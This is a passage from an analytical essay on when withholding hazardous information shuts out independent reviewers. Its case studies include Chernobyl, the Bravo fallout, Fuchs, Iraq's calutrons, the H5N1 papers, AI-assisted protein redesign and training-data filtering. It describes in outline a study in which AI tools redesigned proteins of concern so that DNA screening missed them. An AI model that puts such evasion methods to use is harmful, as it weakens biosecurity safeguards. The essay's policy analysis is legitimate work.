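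The California researchers could not have known this in 2013, and there is no sign that they acted in bad faith. But scientists who withhold a sequence also keep a head start over their rivals, whatever their motives. In a commentary on the later findings, which Lewis and colleagues quote, Keim wrote that it was unethical "to impede research competitors for personal, professional, or commercial motives". An editor can't easily tell such a motive from sincere concern about security. A reviewer with no stake in the discovery could at least have asked for a second laboratory to test the antitoxins before the journal relied on the claim that none worked.

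### The RBMK reactor

On 26 April 1986 a Soviet-designed RBMK reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Ukraine. Soviet officials told an international meeting that August that the operators had broken the rules, and the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, largely accepted their account. Soviet investigators later disclosed much more about the reactor's design, and in 1992 the group revised its view in a report known as INSAG-7, which gave the design far more of the blame.

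One defect was in the control rods, which operators inserted to slow the reactor or shut it down. The lower part of each rod assembly was made of graphite. If most of the rods were fully withdrawn, inserting them all at once first replaced water at the bottom of the core with graphite, which briefly strengthened the chain reaction there. In those conditions, an emergency shutdown could make an accident worse.

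Soviet specialists had known this since 1983, when they observed the effect while testing a new reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania. According to INSAG-7, the chief designer informed the other RBMK plants and said that the design would change, but it never did, and the precautions he recommended were never added to the operating instructions. People seem to have assumed that the dangerous conditions would not arise.

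Those conditions depended on how many rods remained in the core. The rules set a minimum, but INSAG-7 found that operators thought its purpose was to keep power evenly distributed. Nobody had made clear to them that the shutdown system could become dangerous below that minimum. They broke the rule on the night of the accident without understanding what it was for, which is the problem Feynman had described to the colonel.

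In 1975 an accident at an RBMK near Leningrad damaged fuel and revealed serious weaknesses in the design. INSAG-7 reports that the staff at Chernobyl also did not know what had happened there or why, because the organisations running the plants did not exchange the information.

Weapons secrecy may explain part of this last failure. The RBMK was developed from reactors that made plutonium for bombs, and the ministry responsible for nuclear weapons ran the Leningrad plant, while a civilian ministry ran Chernobyl. An accident report would have had to pass from a very secretive organisation to a more open one. But secrecy can't explain why the warning about the control rods had so little effect, because the designer had already sent it to the plants and it would not have helped anyone build a bomb. More likely causes are complacency, pressure to produce electricity, and the cost and embarrassment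 of altering reactors already in service. The decision in 1986 to emphasise the operators' mistakes also protected the institutions that had designed and approved the reactor.

INSAG-7 does not divide the blame between these causes, and any percentage would be a guess. The evidence about the control rods suggests that institutional self-protection and inertia mattered more than the need to keep secrets from foreign enemies. Declassifying the reactor's physics would not have been enough, because somebody outside the design institute also needed the authority to insist on changes. INSAG-7 lists insufficient attention to independent safety review among the accident's underlying causes.

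### When insiders are enough

Organisations that hold hazardous information often reply that outsiders add little, because they know less about the work, take up staff time and may even make the work less safe. In another paper that Schlesser reprints, Paxton calls attempts to control safety details from a distance "misguided", because they encourage workers to believe that someone else is looking after them. Malenfant, who favours independent review, would still keep overseers out of the room during an experiment unless they have at least as much experience as the operators. He also leaves final responsibility for safety with the operators.

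Insiders have often handled hazards well. If Callihan is right, K-25's designers dealt with the danger of a chain reaction before any visitor pointed it out. Paxton says that the builders of the fuel processing plant at Hanford, in Washington State, designed it generously enough that its operators could run it cautiously until they had better data. Outside reviewers can also miss what insiders have already seen, as the committees reviewing the mousepox proposal did.

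The objection is strongest when it concerns how much publication adds to a laboratory's own checks. In the cattle example, full publication raised the chance of discovering the spoiled vaccine from 20% to 80%. If the laboratory already had a separate team that repeated every surprising result with fresh materials, it might have a 75% chance of discovering the problem without publishing. Publication would then add only 5 percentage points instead of 60, and a modest risk of misuse could justify withholding the paper.

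Insiders are most likely to be enough when they know the relevant science and can act on what they find without suffering for it. It also helps if mistakes show up early in ordinary work. Oak Ridge's faulty measurements showed up this way and brought Segrè to the plant, but nobody there had known enough to recognise the greater danger. Slotin's colleagues knew the science but lacked the detachment to stop him. The Soviet designers also knew the science and had three years to act on it, but admitting the full danger would have meant expensive changes to their own reactor.

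A few outsiders can be enough to make up for these weaknesses. Callihan went to Los Alamos shortly before Slotin's accident, and Slotin taught him to assemble nuclear material by hand. According to the Y-12 National Security Complex's *Oak Ridge Critical Experiment Facility (Building 9213)*, this experience led him to design a laboratory at K-25 whose operators worked the controls from a separate, shielded area. Los Alamos suspended assembly by hand only after the accident.

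## Who is actually shut out: determined states and independent reviewers

During the Second World War, the American army kept elementary facts about uranium from the people running its plants at Oak Ridge, who therefore didn't know about dangers that could kill them. This secrecy did not stop the physicist Klaus Fuchs from passing the bomb project's secrets to the Soviet Union, which later built its own bomb.

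Critics of secrecy often generalise from cases like this. Their reasoning, which might be called the asymmetry argument, has four premises:

1. A determined state adversary has its own scientists, spies and instruments.
2. An independent reviewer has only what the holder lawfully releases.
3. A restriction therefore takes little from the state and much from the reviewer.
4. The state is the main danger.

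Critics conclude that the restriction costs more than it gains. The Corson panel reasoned in much this way about American universities in 1982.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow even if every premise is true. Withholding a little information from a state may be worthwhile if it delays a hostile hydrogen bomb by a year, and withholding a lot from reviewers may do no harm if they would have found nothing wrong. The argument is strongest when the possible harms on each side are of similar size.

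### Fallout from the Bravo test

Fallout from a hydrogen bomb is a good test of the argument because the same measurements matter to public safety and bomb design. They show how far from an explosion people need to shelter and how much of the bomb's energy came from splitting atoms.

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Planners thought the most likely yield was 6 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. Fallout fell on inhabited islands to the east and on the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. According to the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Bravo was the only American nuclear test to cause prompt harm to civilians.

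The planners had feared that Soviet ships would collect fallout and learn about the bomb, so they concealed the time of the test and closed a large area of ocean. Hewlett and Holl, the commission's official historians, explain in *A History of the United States Atomic Energy Commission* that planners fixed the eastern edge of this "danger area" mainly for security. They left out two atolls, Rongelap and Ailinginae, because including them would have meant evacuating the inhabitants for the whole series of tests. According to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), the *Lucky Dragon* was 14 miles outside the area, and nobody had warned its crew that a test was imminent. After the accident the US Navy's Pacific command enlarged the area from 57,000 to 570,000 square miles, so a much wider warning had been possible. Secrecy was only part of the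 cause, because the bomb's designers had also badly underestimated the yield.

On 31 March Lewis Strauss, the commission's chairman, released the parts of a report to the president that he thought would not compromise national security (Strauss 1954, *Statement by Lewis L. Strauss*). The National Security Archive calls the press conference he gave that day generally misleading. American specialists had gone to Japan to help with the injured fishermen, but for security reasons they would not tell the Japanese doctors what the ash contained. Japanese scientists analysed ash from the boat themselves. Japan had no atomic secrecy rules, so newspapers soon published the results, and a Soviet diplomat could read them there. After that, the American refusal protected very little and gave the doctors a reason to distrust the Americans.

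Officials took longest to release the size of the contaminated area. By May 1954 military analysts had written a technical report on the fallout hazards of large bombs, but the commission published nothing substantial until 15 February 1955. Val Peterson, who ran the federal civil defence agency, complained in letters that the commission's secretary circulated to its members (McCool, 1955, *Note by the Secretary*). Peterson pointed out that the data had existed for nearly a year. State and local officials still had no basis for planning, and newspapers were printing everything from reassurance to predictions of uninhabitable land hundreds of miles from an explosion.

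Peterson enclosed a draft bulletin for local officials, which explained that an exposed person would receive more radiation in the first hours of fallout than in the rest of the week. Taking cover promptly was therefore a simple way to avoid much of the dose. The draft estimated that with proper precautions American cities could keep deaths and injuries from fallout very low.

Peterson's letter also suggests why the commission had waited. He acknowledged the "delicacy" of the international situation and hoped to release the data without the dramatic effect abroad that officials feared. He did not mention bomb design. The letter is only one piece of evidence about a decision many people influenced, but it indicates that the government was at least partly protecting its reputation. If so, the asymmetry argument understates the problem, because it rests on the assumption that a restriction is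 aimed at an enemy.

### What Lapp and Rotblat worked out

Without waiting for the commission, outsiders such as Ralph Lapp, an American physicist who wrote about civil defence, had recognised that fallout changed the scale of the danger. In *Civil Defenses Outmoded by New H-Bombs*, Lapp counted three leaps in destructive power: the Hiroshima bomb, which struck about 7 square miles; the first American hydrogen bomb test in 1952, whose blast and heat covered 300; and Bravo's fallout.

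In early February 1955 Lapp published an estimate of the dangerous area, using only unclassified information. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Fall-Out* (1955), he put it at about 10,000 square miles downwind of the explosion. About a week later the commission gave a figure of about 7,000. The two estimates may not have used the same threshold of danger, but an outsider without the commission's data had come close enough for practical purposes. The commission had been drafting its statement since at least December, so Lapp may have hastened its release but can't have been the original reason for it.

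Joseph Rotblat, a physicist in London who had worked at Los Alamos until late 1944, drew on the Japanese analyses of the ash. He concluded from the large amount of radioactive debris that most of Bravo's energy had come from fission, and that the bomb must have had a further stage that its makers had not announced. He published this in 1955, soon after the commission's report.

Both men therefore knew more than the commission had lawfully released. The wind had carried Rotblat's evidence onto a fishing boat, and both had learned some of their physics in the wartime bomb project. Few other reviewers could have done what they did. Secrecy kept the finding from ordinary physicians and city officials much more effectively than from these two experts.

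Lapp's success also did not give Peterson what he needed, because a mayor could hardly order evacuation plans based on a magazine article, especially when other articles contradicted it. The report that Strauss (1955) introduced had official authority and covered both Bravo's fallout pattern and protection against fallout. By then, local officials had lost nearly a year of planning, even though a determined outsider could reconstruct the main number.

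### What foreign governments learned from the debris

A state with aircraft that can collect debris from another state's nuclear test can learn a good deal about the bomb. The clearest examples in *The H-Bomb* (Hirsch and Mathews, 1990) are American. Vannevar Bush, who headed a panel that reviewed the evidence from the first Soviet atomic explosion in 1949, testified that this evidence had revealed the bomb's type and how the Soviets had made it. In 1953 a committee under the physicist Hans Bethe concluded from fallout that a new Soviet bomb was not a true hydrogen bomb. Bethe also said that British scientists had told him in 1960 that they got the key idea for their hydrogen bomb from Soviet debris the Americans had given them.

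Accounts differ on what the Soviet Union learned. Bethe thought debris from the 1952 American test, code-named Mike, could "definitely" have shown Soviet scientists that the bomb had compressed its fuel, which was the central secret of the design. He thought they would have needed about the three years that passed between Mike and the first Soviet test of that type, in November 1955. Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore laboratory, also believed the fallout might well have helped them.

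However, Hewlett and Holl report that the weather kept the remains of Mike's cloud over the Pacific for seven days, which made it hard for the Soviets to get samples. Andrei Sakharov, a leading designer of the Soviet bomb, recalled in his memoirs that he and a colleague collected boxes of fresh snow, hoping to find traces of the test, but a chemist absent-mindedly poured the concentrated sample down the drain. Other Soviet weapons scientists later said their country's methods of collecting debris were not yet good enough to help.

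The Soviet scientists had an obvious interest in claiming the invention. Bethe had an interest too, because he and his friend Robert Oppenheimer had lost arguments about the hydrogen bomb, and a possible leak supported those who had wanted to postpone Mike. But Sakharov was describing what happened to a sample, while Bethe was saying what competent analysts could have found. Hirsch and Mathews conclude that nobody knew whether the Soviets had used the information. The evidence now favours the view that they got little from Mike's debris, which suggests that a state with the instruments in principle may not have working ones in the year it needs them.

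The evidence about Bravo is better because a Soviet analysis survives. Emanuel (1955), a scientist in the weapons programme, tried to calculate how much of the bomb's energy had come from fission in *Regarding the Nature of the Fallout Path of the Hydrogen Bomb*, dated 24 August 1955. He started from the radiation doses at six distances that the American commission had published in February. He worked out the wind speed using an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that he attributed to "R.I Len". The page numbers he gives match an article that Lapp published there in June, so the name is probably a garbled version of Lapp's. He took an estimate from Rotblat's article that the fission bomb used as a trigger had yielded half a megaton.

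Emanuel then scaled up the fallout from a small Soviet bomb exploded at ground level in 1954. If the trigger had been the only source of fission, the dose 300 kilometres away would have been 23 times smaller than the Americans had reported. When he assumed that fission had supplied the whole official yield of 14 megatons, his result matched the American figures almost exactly. He concluded that Bravo had contained a large quantity of fissile material, as Rotblat had argued.

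This counts against the asymmetry argument, because a determined state relied on the same public sources as everyone else. Its scientist used safety figures that the commission had released for civil defence, along with the work of two outside critics. His only private source was the Soviet test data. Withholding the figures would therefore have deprived the state of information it used.

The Soviet programme would have gained little from Emanuel's report, which mainly confirmed a conclusion of Rotblat's that anyone could already read. Soviet designers had arrived at the main idea of their own hydrogen bomb in the spring of 1954 and tested it three months after Emanuel wrote. His report could have increased their confidence, but it came too late to give them the design. The report did more for American cities, because its figures gave them their first official basis for protecting people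 from fallout.

American officials recognised that such deductions were possible. In 1956 the commission wanted to announce that it had tested bombs with less fallout. Strauss (1956), in *Release of Redwing Statements*, recorded that the commissioner Willard Libby worried that the wording would let other governments deduce the composition or geometry of the weapons. Libby's concern was reasonable, but the government did not act on it consistently. In 1955 American scientists published the discovery of two new elements in Mike's debris, and in 1959 another physicist inferred from the same debris that the fuel had been compressed. Hirsch and Mathews are surprised that the government let such sensitive material into the open literature. Chemists may have revealed more to foreign designers by announcing the new elements than the commission did by publishing a map of doses.

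### Fuchs and the Smyth Report

Through espionage, a state can learn things that no instrument can measure. Hirsch and Mathews report that Fuchs's information is thought to have brought forward the Soviet fission bomb by one or perhaps two years. This supports the premise that a determined state can get round a restriction, but it also implies that without Fuchs the restriction would have delayed the Soviet bomb by a year or two. Whether the premise holds therefore depends on how well the secret is kept, which varies, and officials can't assume when they impose a restriction that a spy will defeat it.

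A spy also passes on his source's mistakes. Fuchs left Los Alamos in June 1946, when the American plan for a hydrogen bomb was a design called the Super. By the end of 1950, calculations had shown that it would not work. Bethe wrote in a secret history in 1952 that if the Soviets had followed Fuchs's information, it "must have led to the same failure". But Russian documents that became public after the Cold War show that in 1948 Fuchs had also given the Soviets a design he had worked on with the mathematician John von Neumann, which contained an early form of the idea that later succeeded. Soviet scientists apparently did not see its importance until years later.

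The American government itself published an account of the bomb project on 12 August 1945, six days after the bombing of Hiroshima. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth, became known as the Smyth Report. Smyth wanted citizens to be able to judge nuclear policy, and General Groves wanted to show the project's scientists what they could and could not now discuss. The report described the underlying physics and the different ways of producing material for bombs, but it left out implosion, the method used in the Nagasaki bomb.

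Groves's advisers used several tests to decide what Smyth could include. Under one, he could include information that a team of about fifteen scientists could discover in a college laboratory within a year. This was an early way to estimate whether others could get the information without his report, and it treated secrecy as not worthwhile if it would delay them by a year or less.

The omission of implosion fits the asymmetry argument well. Fuchs had described the method to the Soviets before the first test, while the American public got no official account of it until 1951. But it is hard to identify much scrutiny that the omission prevented, since citizens could debate the control of atomic weapons without knowing how explosives compressed plutonium. The omission may well have slowed other countries that had no spy like Fuchs.

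The parts that Smyth did publish probably helped the Soviets, even though their spies had supplied more detail. Soviet officials protected their sources by showing the stolen papers to only a few trusted scientists, so the state had information that most of the thousands of people who had to build the plants did not. The officials could give the Smyth Report to anyone, and they printed some 30,000 copies in Russian in early 1946. An engineer without access to the stolen papers could learn from it which methods the Americans had made to work.

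The Soviet translators also noticed a deletion. The first American printing had mentioned that an unforeseen "poisoning" effect almost prevented the large reactors at Hanford from running. Officials removed the sentence from the edition that Princeton published soon afterwards, and the Russian edition restored it. Removing a sentence already in print marked it as important for anyone who compared the two American versions.

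### Iraq's calutrons

The Soviet Union was an unusually capable adversary. Iraq was determined too, but it had much weaker science and industry, and American publications seem to have helped it more.

After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in June 1981, Iraq began a secret programme to enrich uranium. Its main method used calutrons, machines that separate the two kinds of uranium with large magnets. The United States had built calutrons at Oak Ridge during the Second World War, but stopped enriching uranium with most of them soon afterwards because another method was cheaper. It then declassified much of the technology. Western governments did not expect anyone to choose such an inefficient process, and inspectors discovered the extent of Iraq's programme only in 1991, after the Gulf War.

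Imad Khadduri, an Iraqi nuclear scientist, later recalled finding Manhattan Project reports in the library of Iraq's nuclear research centre. The United States had donated them in the 1950s under Atoms for Peace, a programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology. The reports showed that the method they described worked on an industrial scale, and they described problems the first builders had met. This was valuable to a country choosing among several uncertain routes to a bomb.

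It is unclear how much time the American reports saved Iraq. Jafar Dhia Jafar, who led the work, had trained in Britain and had experience at CERN, the European physics laboratory. Using magnets to enrich uranium relies on the same principle as an ordinary laboratory instrument, so he might well have thought of it without the reports. Iraq also bought large components from European firms, which probably mattered as much as the reports did. Even with this help, the programme had produced only small amounts of slightly enriched uranium after nearly a decade, so a lack of practical skill and industry was evidently a bigger obstacle than a lack of information.

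Iraq nevertheless contradicts the premise that publication gives a determined state little help. It had scientists able to use the American reports, but no spy in Oak Ridge and no experience of building a calutron plant. Withholding the engineering details might have delayed it by some years or pushed it towards a different method. The restriction would also have hindered scientists who used calutrons after the war to produce isotopes for medicine and research. But they needed much less information than an enrichment programme did, and few outside reviewers needed the details to check safety.

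### Knowledge that even states lack

Some knowledge may be difficult for even the strongest states to discover, which Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Einstein case". Bethe thought the successful hydrogen bomb design was close to such a case. He wrote that it had come about "by a series of accidents", and that it would be "a most remarkable coincidence" if the Soviets had followed a similar course.

Later events make that look too strong. Four other countries had hydrogen bombs by 1968, and they can't all have depended on the same accidents. China needed less than three years after its first atomic bomb, and Bethe admitted he could not explain how. France needed eight, despite having started well ahead. Bethe suggested that the French had collected fallout less effectively, but their government had also been slow to make the hydrogen bomb a priority. The French delay at least shows that a rich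 country with its own bombs and good physicists can go without an important idea for years. In such a case, a restriction greatly hinders a determined state, unless the state gets the idea through its spies or instruments.

Many states fall between these extremes. Shevlane and Dafoe consider what would have happened if scientists had freely published research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s. India and Pakistan would each have become better able to destroy the other's cities. The research would have done little for defence, because centrifuge designs don't help anyone build better shelters. Shevlane and Dafoe add that the spread of nuclear weapons may also deter attacks. Pakistan did get centrifuge designs after A. Q. Khan took them from the Netherlands in the 1970s, but withholding them had delayed this by some years.

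### The Goldilocks zone

Publication most helps people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone", who can apply what they read but probably wouldn't have discovered it themselves. People who assume that states are the main danger overlook this group because they ask only how a restriction affects the strongest adversary.

In the cattle example, the paper added 0.4 percentage points to the amateurs' chance of success and 12 points to that of the group with two trained virologists. Suppose a state has a 95% chance of finding the alteration without the paper, and an 80% chance of success once it knows it. The paper then adds 4 points to the state's chance of success (5% of 80%). Publication therefore helps the virologists most, even though the state is by far the most dangerous of the three.

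If the state and the virologists were equally likely to attempt an outbreak and would do equal damage, the paper would therefore add three times as much danger through the virologists as through the state. The state might cause a larger outbreak, which would offset this, but it might also be less willing to start one, because it has its own cattle and other countries can punish its government. Either way, the fact that the state would find the alteration anyway doesn't show that a restriction is useless.

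In the Einstein case, the zone includes even the strongest actors. If the state had only a 5% chance of finding the alteration, publication would add 76 percentage points instead of 4, and withholding the paper would hinder the state more than any other actor.

For nuclear weapons, the threat is more plausibly from states, since small groups can't build uranium enrichment plants. Restriction could then hinder weaker states such as Iraq. Details of how to run an enrichment plant help such a state more than knowledge of how to design a fission bomb, which the Livermore experiment suggested competent physicists could work out from open sources. AI differs again, since foreign developers can copy some of a model's abilities from its answers without access to the model itself.

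### Reviewers with clearances

Scientists with security clearances can see the secrets and understand them, so not all reviewers are limited to what the holder releases. How much their review helps depends on whether they can disagree with the people who gave them access.

The General Advisory Committee, leading scientists who advised the Atomic Energy Commission, unanimously opposed developing the Super in late 1949, but President Truman decided to go ahead in January 1950. Within months, calculations by Stanislaw Ulam and others showed that the design would need far more tritium, a scarce form of hydrogen, than its chief advocate, Edward Teller, had estimated. Further work suggested that the reaction would probably die out. Bethe later wrote that the committee's technical doubts had proved far more justified than its members had dreamed. He and another physicist, Richard Garwin, told Hirsch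 and Mathews that scientists could have made the decisive calculations and measurements before Truman's decision.

These cleared reviewers were competent, sceptical and largely right about the design, but they could not make the government wait or explain their technical doubts to the public. They had also opposed the weapon on moral and political grounds, so Truman's advisers could suspect that their politics had shaped their technical judgment. Publishing the calculations might have settled that question, but the Soviets would also have learned not to waste time on the Super.

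Oppenheimer had been the committee's chairman. In 1954 the commission withdrew his clearance after a hearing in which his opposition to the Mike test counted as evidence against him. Strauss, the commission's chairman, had convened the hearing panel and had disagreed with Oppenheimer about the role of nuclear weapons (McMillan, 2018, *The Ruin of J. Robert Oppenheimer*). The panel had other grounds, including Oppenheimer's past association with Communists and his lies to security officers. Even so, any adviser could see that a man who disagreed with Strauss had lost his access. A reviewer who could lose access the same way does not fully meet the definition of independence, even if he has never worked for the commission's laboratories.

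Selective disclosure can also make cleared experts look more united than they are. After many sheep died near the Nevada test site in 1953, the commission's studies concluded that fallout was not responsible, according to Hewlett and Holl. When the owners sued, every expert witness in court agreed with the commission. In 1982 the same judge vacated his original decision, finding that officials had committed a fraud on the court by suppressing some scientists' contrary opinions. An appeals court later overturned that ruling, so the fraud remains disputed. But the owners had never heard the dissenting scientists' opinions, so they could hardly have questioned those scientists.

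Some cleared reviewers had more secure positions. In early 1956 Libby declared that nuclear testing posed no danger to human health. Another commissioner, Thomas Murray, questioned some of his data and objected to such a confident statement, and the commission's report to Congress was much more cautious. Murray had the same access as Libby, and Strauss could not dismiss him, because the president appointed commissioners for fixed terms. Cleared review can therefore correct an official claim when the reviewer's position is secure, but it is much weaker when the holder of the secret chooses the reviewers and can dismiss them.

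### The version that survives

The argument that restricting information shuts out independent reviewers but not determined states is wrong as a general claim. Spies and instruments sometimes fail, and states differ greatly in what they can discover or build. Reviewers occasionally have security clearances or physical evidence, such as radioactive ash from a boat. A narrower version is sound. Restricting a particular piece of information does more harm than good when every serious attacker either already has it or can do little with it, and outsiders need it to protect themselves or to check an official claim.

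The size of Bravo's contaminated area met both conditions. The Soviet Union could do little more with it than check a conclusion that Rotblat had published, and no small group could use it to build a hydrogen bomb. Civil defence officials needed it at once. The composition of the ash revealed more about the bomb, so whether to release it was a harder question until Japanese scientists published it. After that, the Americans had little reason to keep it from the doctors.

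Detailed calutron reports fail the test because Iraq could use them and would have struggled to replace them. The implosion method also failed it, at least in 1945. The Soviets already had the method, but other governments did not, and few people needed it to protect themselves.

For the altered cattle virus, the narrower argument could justify warning farmers that the vaccine may fail, but it would not justify publishing the alteration. Farmers need the warning, and it would still leave the two virologists to find the alteration themselves, which a capable state could probably do but they might not.

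## Restrictions that let reviewers in

If the cattle laboratory warned farmers but withheld the alteration, outside virologists would be unable to check its finding. The laboratory could try to avoid this by showing the alteration only to those virologists. Such arrangements differ in who gets access, who vets those people, what they may publish afterwards, and how they can fail.

### Redaction and the H5N1 papers

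When a journal redacts a paper, anyone can read and criticise what remains, and nobody has to vet the readers. But some readers need the missing part, as other laboratories did with the botulinum toxin. A dispute over bird flu research in 2011 and 2012 showed how hard it is to get that part to them.

The H5N1 bird flu virus rarely infects people and doesn't spread easily between them, but about 60% of people known to have caught it had died. Until 2011 nobody knew whether it could evolve to spread between mammals. That September Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist, told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had made it contagious in ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who has laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, reached the same general conclusion with a different experiment. Lewis and colleagues note that all of Fouchier's mutations already existed in wild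 bird flu strains, though never together in one strain.

The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent committee, to review both papers before publication. In December 2011 the board unanimously advised the journals to publish the general conclusions without the methods or the specific mutations. The members called this advice unprecedented in the life sciences in a statement reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They thought governments could begin preparing once they knew such a virus was possible, but the details might help someone make one.

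But laboratories that monitor bird flu wanted the list of mutations so they could look for them in samples. According to NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012), the journals would consider redacted papers only if such laboratories could get the full details some other way. The government started looking for a way to provide them.

In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought 22 people to Geneva, where they read the full and redacted versions under tight security. They could not settle who would decide on access, by what criteria, or whether recipients could keep the details confidential, because the laboratories were scattered across many countries and any scheme would need international agreement on security and liability. *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (CIDRAP News, 2012) reports that American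 and Dutch export rules were another obstacle. The group also heard that knowledgeable scientists could easily work out what the editors had removed, because the methods were not new. It concluded that redaction was "not viable" for these papers, given how urgently public health laboratories needed the results.

Even a working scheme would have excluded some useful people. In *Should the new flu stay secret or does secrecy kill*, Zimmer (2011) quoted an argument, apparently by the virologist Vincent Racaniello, that the best experiments often come from unknown scientists who take a fresh interest in a problem.

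The board met again in late March to consider revised papers. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's after some scientific corrections. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons.

The majority no longer thought the papers described a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. One author had clarified that his airborne virus killed ferrets only when researchers put it directly into the animals' noses or windpipes. The majority also thought the mutations could help governments judge which wild strains were dangerous and choose strains for vaccines. Withholding the mutations might damage international cooperation, since other countries would see the United States as hiding health information.

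The six dissenters thought Fouchier's altered virus appeared as dangerous as its parent strain, and that his paper would directly help someone misuse it. They also doubted the paper would do much good soon. Wild viruses might evolve by a different route, so looking for the laboratory's mutations could distract people from more important ones. Existing surveillance was also too slow to catch a highly transmissible virus before it spread.

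The dissenters had a good argument about surveillance, but it did not address the majority's point about cooperation. The two sides interpreted the same evidence about the virus's danger differently. Questioning the authors had changed most board members' minds about the hazard. A small group with full access can therefore correct an exaggerated impression of danger before publication.

Michael Osterholm, one of the dissenters, charged in a leaked letter that officials had chosen the board's agenda and speakers to bring about a reversal. He also wrote that Fouchier had told the board of a further, unpublished result that raised the same problem, and that the board had therefore only postponed dealing with it. The reversal kept a limited form of redaction, because the board advised Fouchier to leave out any additional information that would enable someone to make a virus both highly lethal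 and airborne. In April, NIH director Francis Collins and the US health secretary accepted the board's advice.

When the board asked in March about a way to share the details privately, officials said they were still looking for one. The board therefore had to choose between giving the mutations to everyone and keeping them from the laboratories that wanted them. Members on both sides called for a system of controlled access, but it is hard to know whether having one would have changed any votes. More than a decade later, *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* still recommended that the United States develop criteria for redaction and secure platforms for sharing sensitive data.

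### Managed access

In November 2012 the board suggested that it may be right to delay publishing a dangerous finding until countermeasures are widely available. A study led by Microsoft later did this, and then put the most sensitive material under managed access.

Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen orders for dangerous sequences. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) used freely available AI software to redesign proteins of concern, and the screening software could not reliably detect the redesigned versions. The team worked on computers, so they did not show how many of the redesigned proteins would have been harmful.

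Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains how the team handled the discovery. The team began the project in late 2023 and worked confidentially for ten months with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and others to develop fixes, which greatly improved detection. It published in *Science* in October 2025, after the fixes were in wide use, so that other scientists could learn about the problem.

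The paper did not include all the data and code. A nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), holds the rest, sorted into tiers by how dangerous it is. Researchers who want it must state who they are, where they work and what they intend to do. A committee of biosecurity experts decides on each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that limits what they may disclose. The arrangement also provides for releasing material when the danger subsides and for another organisation to take over if IBBIS can't continue.

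This is better for independent scrutiny than the arrangement under which Oppenheimer lost his clearance, because Microsoft does not decide which critics may see its work. Microsoft paid for the scheme, but through an endowment, which gives it less influence than a grant it could decline to renew. The non-disclosure terms are a greater concern. If a reviewer finds that one of the fixes doesn't work, she can tell IBBIS, but her evidence may be the sequences she has promised not to reveal. Readers would then have to decide whether to believe her or the authors without seeing that evidence. The agreements would allow better scrutiny if they guaranteed reviewers the right to publish their conclusions and let a second approved reviewer check the evidence.

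There is little public evidence about how well access has worked since. There seem to be no public figures on how many people have applied to IBBIS or how many it has approved. *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools*, by Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi, describes how a consortium of biosecurity groups responded jointly to the Microsoft-led study and to a later one on toxins split into parts. The groups have also drawn up data-sharing agreements and are setting up a permanent working group. Joint action matters because a flaw in one screening tool is often present in others. The two responses are some evidence that the people who must repair a flaw can share it in confidence more than once, though Alexanian and Beal also worked on the Microsoft-led study. They are little evidence of whether a sceptical stranger can get access.

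A formal route to access may also be slow. In October 2025 the European Union opened a process for researchers to request internal data from large technology companies. By May 2026 almost 50 requests had been filed, but no researcher had yet obtained access, according to *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026). Those data raise different concerns from hazardous information, such as privacy, but anyone relying on outside scrutiny should still check how many reviewers have gained access.

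Microsoft's team succeeded where the H5N1 negotiators had failed partly because fewer people needed the information. The makers of screening software are few and easy to identify, while the laboratories that monitor bird flu are numerous and work under many governments. If each recipient of a secret has an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 6% with 6 recipients and about 87% with 200. The cattle laboratory could plausibly send its alteration to six vaccine laboratories, but if every veterinary clinic needed it, managed access would offer little more protection than publication.

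Several groups want to extend managed access to AI tools for biology, and Anthropic's Project Glasswing applies a similar idea to an AI model with strong hacking abilities. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) summarises a framework with four levels of risk, proposed in January 2026 by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. Anyone could use the safest tools without checks, while users of the most dangerous ones would have to document their projects and work under their institution's oversight. Developers could watch for misuse by keeping a model on their own computers and letting people use it over the internet.

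The academic who wrote that summary doubts that universities would adopt the framework. Promotion committees have only recently begun to credit openly released software, and most would not see a managed release as a comparable achievement. Someone would also have to pay to run the service for years. These practical objections matter because much of the software comes from university laboratories.

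*Know your scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes that research institutions vet and vouch for their own researchers, an idea borrowed from the checks banks make to prevent money laundering. A university can judge a researcher's background better than a software company can. But the scheme would leave out people with no institution, and a university might hesitate to vouch for someone who wanted to investigate its own laboratories. An independent appeals body would help with both problems.

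### Keeping data out of AI training

A developer can leave dangerous material from published papers out of an AI model's training data. The papers stay in libraries, so human reviewers can still read everything they could before, and nobody has to vet readers or limit what they publish. The aim is to keep the model from helping novices use what the papers describe.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this on language models that were small even for the time, with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They compiled a list of terms that often appear in texts relevant to biological weapons. Their strictest filter discarded every document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8% of the main training data. A milder version passed some of the suspect documents to a second program, which kept those it classified as harmless. The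 researchers then trained models from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered data.

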